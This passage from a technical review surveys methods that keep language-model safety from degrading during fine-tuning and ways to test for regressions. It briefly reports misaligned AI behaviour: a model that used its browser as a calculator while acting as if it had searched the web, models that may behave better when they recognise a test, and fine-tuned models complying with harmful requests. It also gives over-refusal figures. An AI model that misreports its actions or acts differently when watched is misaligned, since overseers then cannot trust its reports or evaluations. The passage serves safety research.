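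This filter is the opposite of the one Pham and colleagues used because the two teams wanted to prevent different problems. Pham's tests count the harmful requests that a model carries out, a problem that refusal examples address directly. Kaczér's tests use ordinary questions that a misaligned model answers badly, and these call for good answers rather than refusals. A developer concerned about both problems needs examples of refusals and of good answers to ordinary questions.

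The misaligned models used for scoring were trained on different domains from the new task data. For example, to protect a model learning insecure code, the researchers chose examples using models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. A developer can therefore use the method without having seen the task data. But the developer still needs models that show the relevant kind of misbehaviour, and an example that guards against a different failure may get a low score.

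Scoring takes fairly little compute. With K misaligned models, each candidate requires K + 1 forward passes, and the developer can reuse the scores for later fine-tuning runs.

### Choosing reference and task examples together

Different task data may endanger different behaviours, and a fixed score does not account for this. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualSelect, which chooses reference examples according to the current task update and then drops task examples that conflict with them.

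The method compares gradients. Let g_task be the average gradient on recent task examples, and let ℓ and g be the loss and gradient on one reference example. That example's score is

$$a = \ell - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g,\,g_{\text{task}})$$

where μ and λ are fixed weights. The score is high if the model currently fits the safe response poorly and if learning the task would make the fit worse. Suppose that μ/λ is 1. A reference example with a loss of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.6 scores 1.1, while one with a loss of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.8 scores only 0.1. The second has the higher loss, but learning the task will reduce it anyway.

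At the start of each pass over the data, DualSelect takes the highest-scoring 10% of the available reference examples and averages their gradients to get g_ref. It then scores each task example by

$$b = \ell - \mu\cos(g,\,g_{\text{ref}})$$

and keeps those with the lowest scores until they make up 90% of the answer tokens in each batch. Finally, it adds ρ × g_ref to the gradient on those task examples before updating the weights, with ρ = 0.2 working best.

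The correction doesn't guarantee that every update improves the selected reference examples. A small step improves them only if the combined gradient is within 90 degrees of g_ref. If g_ref and the task gradient have the same length, this holds at ρ = 0.2 only when their cosine similarity is above −0.2. Dropping conflicting task examples makes the condition more likely to hold.

To measure the effect of reference selection alone, the researchers kept the choice of task examples fixed and varied only the references. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary instructions and potentially unsafe data, then had a judge compare the resulting model's responses with those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally safe.

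| How the reference examples were chosen | Safety win rate |
|---|---|
| At random, once | 80.8% |
| At random, again before each pass | 81.7% |
| Highest loss, once | 82.9% |
| Highest loss and greatest average conflict, once | 84.5% |
| DualSelect | 88.0% |

Randomly chosen references produced most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. DualSelect added another seven points, which makes selection worthwhile if it is acceptable for training to take 1.34 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Using all the available references gave worse results than using a selected 10%, so a larger set isn't necessarily better when every example has the same weight.

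In a separate measurement, attack success fell from 52.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 15.8%, while over-refusal rose by 1.1 points to 5.8%. Two methods that filter task data had over-refusal rates of 10.4% and 7.7%.

Half of the win rate comes from HH, a dataset from the same source as the reference examples, and half from HEx-PHI, which better tests whether the protection extends beyond those examples. DualSelect scored 84.9% on HEx-PHI, slightly below the 85.4% of TOSS, a method that filters individual tokens from the task data. DualSelect's lead in the combined win rate therefore depends on HH, the test closest to its reference examples.

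Filtering the task data alone is probably not enough. In one comparison by Guo and colleagues, replacing 100 random harmless examples with the 100 that conflicted least with safety lowered attack success only from 83.0% to 54.2%.

Outside safety research, Bai, Yeh and colleagues address the cost of this kind of selection in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*. They point out that storage is getting cheaper while running large models is getting more expensive, so their method works within a fixed computing budget. It prioritizes old examples on which the new training has made the model worse.

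### Giving the weakest group more weight

A developer can also let training set the weights. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_s\; L_s(\theta)$$

In practice, the software keeps a probability q for each group, which determines how often it samples from that group or how much weight it gives it. After each step, it raises the probabilities of groups with high losses:

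$$q_s \leftarrow \frac{q_s\,e^{\eta L_s}}{\sum_t q_t\,e^{\eta L_t}}$$

If the three strata above start with equal probabilities and their failure rates of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 are used as losses, a single update with η = 5 changes the probabilities to 11%, 16% and 73%. As the model improves on tool requests, the other strata regain weight.

Group DRO can waste training effort on a group that is hard for every model. If the starting model already failed on 38% of tool requests, a 40% failure rate after training is mostly inherited. To prevent regressions, a developer should use the increase over the starting model's failure rate as the loss. The raw failure rate may be better for a developer who wants the safest possible model, but good answers will then have to come from a source other than the starting model.

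In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) group safety examples by whether the model forgets them, rather than by subject, and apply group DRO to those groups. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data and repeatedly tested it on the examples from its safety training. An example counted as vulnerable if the model's response to it became harmful at any point.

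The model forgot many of the same examples across different fine-tuning tasks and amounts of harmful data. These vulnerable examples were a minority, and small changes to the model's parameters affected performance on them more than on the rest. Ordinary training weights every example equally, so the larger, more robust group dominates the gradient.

Their method, VAA, trains on both groups with probabilities that adapt as above. It also trains the model to keep responding safely when its weights move in a harmful direction:

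$$f_s(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_s(\theta) + \lambda\,L_s(\theta+\epsilon_s)$$

Here ε_s is a small change in the weights that raises the loss on group s as fast as possible, and λ grows from 0 to 1 during training. Developers apply VAA during the original safety training, before anyone fine-tunes the model for a new task.

When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was later fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, an average of 24.8% of its responses across four tasks were harmful, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training. With film reviews and no harmful data, the share fell from 23.1% to 12.4%. The same groups also helped on Qwen2.5-7B, though the researchers had identified them using a Llama model.

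Variants of VAA show how much the weighting matters. On film reviews with 10% harmful data, ordinary safety training gave 32.9%.

| Weighting of the two groups | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 20.0% |
| Adaptive, with 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Inverse to group size | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.3% |
| Robust examples only | 34.0% |

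Training only on the vulnerable examples did worse than ignoring the groups, probably because it discarded most of the data. Weighting inversely to group size, which resembles equal allocation, also did worse, so equal weights may not always be the safe choice. The adaptive method tolerated some sorting errors, so a developer may not need perfect labels. These results are also averages over all test requests, so they don't show how much the vulnerable kinds improved.

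### Limiting how many examples degrade

Group DRO still averages within each group, so a few severe failures can go unnoticed. Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the number of such failures directly. They measure degradation on the i-th reference example by Δ_i, the drop in the log-probability of its safe response during fine-tuning.

Their proof that a small average can hide large degradations uses a constructed example. It has an average limit μ, a higher threshold τ for unacceptable degradation, and a fraction α such that ατ is less than μ. A fraction α of the prompts degrade by slightly more than τ, and the rest stay the same. The average degradation is then slightly above ατ, which can still be within μ.

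With μ = 0.05 nats, τ = 1 and α = 0.04, 4% of prompts can degrade by 1.25 nats each, since 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05. The safe response to each of those prompts becomes about 3.5 times less likely. If no prompt improves, an average degradation of 0.05 nats limits the share of prompts that degrade by more than 1 nat to fewer than 5%. If some do improve, that limit no longer holds. For example, 90% of prompts could improve by 0.5 nats while the other 10% degraded by 4.5, and the average would be zero.

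Entesari and Fazlyab therefore require that at most a fraction α of the n reference examples degrade by more than τ:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > \tau] \le \alpha$$

The term in the sum is 1 for an example over the threshold and 0 otherwise. It gives training no useful gradient, because a small change in Δ usually leaves it the same. They replace it with a sloping function that is never smaller:

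$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big) - \alpha \le 0$$

Any model that satisfies this condition also satisfies the original one. The main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these values, 1 + β(Δ − τ) equals 10Δ, so the condition requires the average of the positive degradations to be at most 0.005 nats.

The method therefore still limits an average in these experiments, but improvements on some examples can't cancel damage on others. The limit is strict enough that the case above, in which 4% of prompts degrade by 1.25 nats, exceeds it tenfold. However, a stratum that makes up 1% of the set could still degrade by 0.5 nats on average without exceeding it. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.2 made little difference in the paper's tests, so the exact fraction may matter less than you'd expect from the name "chance-constrained".

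The update rule changes the ordinary training step only when that step would use up the remaining allowance too quickly. The direction of each update is

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda^*\nabla g, \qquad \lambda^* = \max\left(0,\;\frac{-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}+\kappa g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\right)$$

where κ controls how fast g may approach zero. Suppose the model is exactly at the limit, so g = 0, and the task step is (1, 0) while ∇g is (1, 1). The task step would increase g. The formula gives λ* = 0.5 and changes the step to (0.5, −0.5), which still makes progress in the task direction without increasing g. A-GEM, the gradient method described with the replay experiments, would also remove the conflicting part. But this rule allows some conflict while the model is within the limit and pushes it back once it exceeds the limit.

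In the experiments, harmful examples made up half of the task data, and the reference set held 5,000 BeaverTails examples. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful responses, followed by the task accuracy in percent. Results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three runs. SST-2 tests how well a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model and task | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeGrad | AsFT | Chance-constrained |
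|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 44.5 / 96.7 | 37.1 / 95.2 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 49.5 / 54.2 | 34.8 / 13.8 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 60.4 / 98.3 | 52.9 / 97.2 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 61.3 / 31.7 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 83.1 / 100.0 | 80.0 / 98.2 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
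| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 82.4 / 35.8 | 79.6 / 20.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The constraint kept harm close to the starting level in every case, and results on a third task, news classification, were similar. On GSM8K, it allowed more learning than AsFT did, but the smaller Qwen model reached less than half the accuracy it achieved with ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

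The models already gave many harmful responses when the experiments began. The researchers had first given each model extra safety training on BeaverTails, but this raised harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% on the larger Qwen. The constraint then preserved the unsafe behaviour, as would any constraint that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour.

The worst responses also seem to have deteriorated. The researchers used a classifier to estimate the probability that each response was harmful, then took the 90th percentile of these estimates. On the larger Qwen model, it rose from 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.82 and 0.86 on the three tasks, even though the share of harmful responses barely changed. The variation between runs makes the increase uncertain, but a method designed to control rare, severe failures should at least keep this number from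 rising.

Small batches may contribute to the problem. The method estimates g from only ten reference examples at a time, so a stratum that makes up 1% of the reference set would be missing from about 90% of batches. A developer could instead include every important stratum in each batch and apply a separate limit to each stratum.

### Strata that nobody listed

None of these methods can protect a stratum that is missing from the examples, except through spillover. If a set contains no Hindi examples, there is no Hindi penalty to weight more heavily. Group DRO looks for the worst result only among the listed groups, and a limit on degraded examples counts only those in the set. DualSelect can select only from the references it is given, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its performance can depend on what those references cover.

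A stratum can also go unnoticed inside a larger one. Suppose a developer groups requests only by harm category, and 1% of the malware requests involve tools. If the model fails on 40% of those and 2% of the rest, the malware group's failure rate is 2.4%, and group DRO will treat it as one of the safer groups. Reserving 50 places in the set for random requests from real use would help a little, but a stratum that makes up 1% of real use would still have a 60% chance of being missed entirely.

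## How to test for regressions the reference set cannot show

A test can reveal damage in a stratum missing from the reference set only if it includes that stratum. Many published tests don't, because the researchers took their test prompts from the same dataset as their reference set.

### Reference and test examples from the same source

Entesari and Fazlyab took their reference set, the harmful examples in their task data and their 700 test prompts from BeaverTails. The classifier that scored the responses also came from the BeaverTails project. The test prompts were separate from the reference set, so the results show protection for new requests of a similar kind. But if BeaverTails lacks some kind of request, so do the reference set and the test, and a regression on those requests cannot affect the score.

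*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) also takes all its harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with separate subsets for preparing the method, fine-tuning and testing. *Token Buncher* (2025) tests on HarmBench and StrongREJECT to reduce overfitting in the evaluation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took their replay buffer from WildJailbreak and their harmful test requests from four other collections.

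*HyperSafe* (2026) presents a method for restoring the safety of fine-tuned models and tests it on both kinds of data. On BeaverTails prompts held out from training, the method left 0.1% of responses harmful, compared with 53.6% for Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter. On AdvBench and HEx-PHI, which were not used to train the method, it left 0.0% harmful, compared with 6.5% and 6.7% for the filter. The method remained effective on these datasets, but its lead over the filter shrank from 53 percentage points to less than 7. Testing only on BeaverTails would have made the filter look much worse by comparison.

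Using several public tests helps, but their results can differ. After medical fine-tuning, one Llama-3.1-8B model in the study by Seth and colleagues refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. The public tests may also all miss what matters for a particular product. The same researchers fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, then tried to repair its safety by editing the weights.

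| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Unfair lending requests refused | Answers that cited traits such as sex or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| After the repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% |

The repaired model looks safer than the original on general requests, but it discriminates far more often on lending prompts. The lending percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, so refusals probably fell from two to none, which could be chance. The rise in discriminatory answers from 16 to 23 is stronger evidence of a regression.

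### Leaving one stratum out

A developer can leave a known stratum out of the reference set to simulate one that nobody has thought of and that therefore can't be tested directly.

1. Choose a stratum, such as Hindi, and collect about 300 harmful requests from it, along with similar harmless ones.
2. Remove all examples of that stratum from the reference set. Fill their places with examples from other strata, so that the set stays the same size.
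3. Fine-tune the starting model twice on the same task data, once with the reduced set and once without any set.
4. Test the starting model and both fine-tuned models on the requests from step 1, with the same generation settings and the same judge.
5. Restore the stratum, remove a different one and repeat. The run without a set can serve for every stratum.

Removing a harm category cleanly takes some work, because one request can belong to several categories. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a procedure for experiments that use one category to choose which weights to remove and another to test the effect. A model labels each example with every category that applies, and the researchers keep only examples in the first category but not the second. They then check by hand for remaining overlap, remove overlapping test prompts, and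 run the experiment only if at least 50 examples remain.

The two fine-tuning runs should differ only in the reference set. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, ordinary fine-tuning took 936 updates per task and replay took 1,032, so they needed the control run with both replay losses set to zero. Attack success also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points when they repeated training with different seeds. With that much variation, two single runs need to differ by about 7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

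Let S, U and P be the harmful rates of the starting model, the unprotected model and the protected model on the omitted stratum. Then

$$P - S = (U - S) + (P - U)$$

The left side is the regression. On the right, the first term is the damage the task data cause alone, and the second is the effect of the reference set. When P − S is positive, a value of P − U near zero indicates a gap, and a positive value indicates displacement. A negative P − U means spillover prevented some of the damage.

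Some of Entesari and Fazlyab's results for Qwen-3.5-4B show why a developer needs both comparisons. After training on film reviews with harmful examples mixed in, the unprotected model gave harmful responses 54.6% of the time, up from 35.0%.

| Method | Harmful responses | Compared with the starting model | Compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | +9.5 points | −10.1 points |
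| Booster | 66.5% | +31.5 points | +11.9 points |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | +33.8 points | +14.2 points |

All three models regressed. In the last column, SafeGrad prevented about half of the damage, while Booster and Vaccine did worse than no protection. But this isn't a clean test for displacement. Booster and Vaccine change the original safety training, and theirs lasted 20 passes while the others' lasted three, so their models may have been more harmful before fine-tuning began. The test requests also resembled the safety data.

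### The same request in different contexts

Models trained on insecure code and good chat responses can behave well in plain chat and badly in a code template. To find such differences, a developer can write each request once and present it in several contexts, such as plain chat, a code template, a session with tools and the fourth turn of a conversation. If the requests differed between contexts, a higher rate of harmful responses in one context might only mean that its requests were harder to refuse.

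The quantity to calculate is the change in one context minus the change in another:

$$(P_{\text{code}} - S_{\text{code}}) - (P_{\text{chat}} - S_{\text{chat}})$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the harmful rate from 4% to 5% in chat and from 20% to 35% in code. The excess regression in code is 14 points, which is the 15-point rise in code minus the 1-point rise in chat. The developer inherited the initial 20% from the starting model, so it isn't part of the regression.

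Small changes in context can make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same harmful requests with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the weights were identical. They also reworded requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B carried out 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those reworded in the most effective style. A low rate in some styles is weak evidence of safety, because a model may fail to understand an encoded request rather than refuse it.

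### Counting answers that turn unsafe

A model can regress on particular prompts while its average stays the same. Suppose it gives unsafe answers to 15 of 300 requests both before and after fine-tuning. The rate is 5% both times, but fine-tuning may have fixed 12 of the original failures and created 12 new ones. If all 12 new failures involve tools and none of the fixed ones do, the model has regressed on requests that involve tools.

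The developer should therefore count the prompts whose answers turn from safe to unsafe (b) and from unsafe to safe (c). The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changes in both directions are equally likely:

$$p = \min\left\{1,\; 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\,2^{-(b+c)}\right\}$$

Six new failures and no fixes give p = 0.03. Twelve new failures and twelve fixes give p = 1 because they cancel out, so the developer also has to apply the test within each stratum and read the answers that changed.

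Reading the model's responses to problems it no longer solves can reveal the cause. On 200 mathematics problems, Latif and colleagues found 16 that only the original model solved and 6 that only the GRPO-trained model solved. In 15 of the 16, the trained model gave no final answer in the required form, so the problem was mostly unfinished responses rather than bad reasoning.

Some answers change by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's responses are. The judge's verdict changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, without any fine-tuning. Testing the starting model twice shows how many changes to expect from chance.

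Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise. If two identical models each have a 10% chance of answering any prompt unsafely, a single response to each of 300 prompts produces about 27 false safe-to-unsafe changes. With eight responses per prompt, the developer can flag only prompts that go from no unsafe responses to at least four. This should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, and generating new responses to the flagged prompts can rule out most false alarms that remain.

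### How much a test result can prove

The formula for the chance of missing a stratum, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests when the true failure rate is p. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit after a perfect result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
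| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes 300 tests spread evenly over 30 strata therefore has an overall limit of 1%, but a limit of 26% in each stratum. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports harm separately for categories left out of narrow safety training, which is good practice. But its 240 prompts cover six categories, an average of 40 each, and even a perfect score on 40 prompts would leave a limit of about 7%.

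Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 responses to ten prompts don't count as 300 independent tests. Repeated responses are more useful for comparing models, as two evaluations by Latif and colleagues show. Both used the same trained models, the same 200 harmful requests and one response per request. For comparison, the last column repeats the main results, which used eight responses per request. Negative numbers mean fewer unsafe responses.

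| Comparison | First evaluation | Second evaluation | Eight responses per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO minus the untrained model | +3.0 points | −5.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Evolution strategies, with anchor minus without | −7.0 points | −2.5 points | −3.8 points |

GRPO looked harmful in the first evaluation and helpful in the second. Both used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and should give the same response every time, but at most one response in a hundred was identical. The rest typically matched for a few hundred characters and then diverged, probably because tiny rounding differences had changed one token. For almost 99% of the saved answers, the judge gave the same verdict in all five re-gradings, so it was not the cause.

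A formula in the same paper explains how to reduce this noise. If pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe response to prompt i, the variance of the measured rate with n prompts and K responses to each is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\right]$$

Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term, which comes from randomness in the responses. The first term comes from differences between prompts, and it largely cancels when two models answer the same prompts. Suppose that 20 of 200 prompts have an 80% chance of an unsafe response and the rest have a 5% chance. For two equally safe models, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points with one response per prompt and 0.9 points with eight. If each model answered its own random sample of prompts, the standard error with eight responses per prompt would be 2.4 points.

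A paired bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for this cancellation. Latif and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random from their 200, with repeats allowed, and kept every model's responses to each chosen prompt together. They repeated this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, which only repeated training can measure.

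### Harmless requests and scoring errors

Replay can make a model safer on harmful requests while sharply raising over-refusal, so tests of the omitted stratum need harmless requests as well. Training can also reduce over-refusal while making a model less safe. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studies models that were trained further after some of their layers were removed. A Qwen model originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A test of harmless prompts alone would have shown only a 45-point improvement.

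The scoring has to distinguish helpful answers from evasive ones. When Latif and colleagues tested harmless prompts, neither the original model nor the one with anchored weights gave any unsafe responses. But their scoring counted refusals as safe, so the test could not detect over-refusal.

*UpSafe°C* (2025) separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, its method modestly raised full refusals, from 26.2% to 30.1%. Partial refusals rose from 2.2% to 9.7%, for a combined increase of 11 points. Some partial refusals may still be useful, since their median length was 2,227 characters, compared with 48 for full refusals.

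Scoring errors can also look like regressions. The refusal detector in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* at first missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. A detector that searches for English phrases would miss every refusal in Hindi. The corrected detector agreed with hand labels on 92% of 240 responses, split equally across model families and prompt types. A developer should do a similar check in every stratum.

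A safety test should count missing answers separately from safe ones. In one of Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7% without making the model any safer.

### Tests built from real use

Leaving out known strata shows how far protection spreads, but a developer needs other data, such as real conversations, to find strata missing from the list. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that samples messages at random from users' conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after each message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and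 graders measure how often known kinds occur. A developer who fine-tunes a model could also generate replies from the starting model, which would give a paired comparison on real requests.

The audit would have caught a problem in GPT-5.1 that no existing category covered: the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

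The method also predicts changes in known problems. Among categories of prohibited content whose real frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused problems before. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator behaviour per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause was probably a mismatch between the test environment and the real product.

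Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check, which compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

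Developers without their own traffic can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is useful but not much better than chance.

The main weakness of random samples is that they can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing. If such a method could identify 1% of traffic that contained 80% of the failures, 10,000 conversations from that 1% would include about eight. To estimate the overall failure rate, the developer would have to sample the remaining traffic separately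 and weight each sample's failure rate by its share of traffic. The second sample could also catch unfamiliar kinds of failure, which a classifier built around known failures may overlook.

Developers can also build tests from incidents. OpenAI did this after failures in a long-running model it was using internally, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But if a developer adds every example of a newly discovered failure to the reference set, none remain for an independent test, so it is better to keep some back.

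Past conversations can't represent customers a company doesn't have yet. A company that has served only English speakers has no Hindi conversations to replay, so it must write or buy Hindi tests before it launches in India. After the launch, it can repeat the test with recent conversations and find out what those customers ask.
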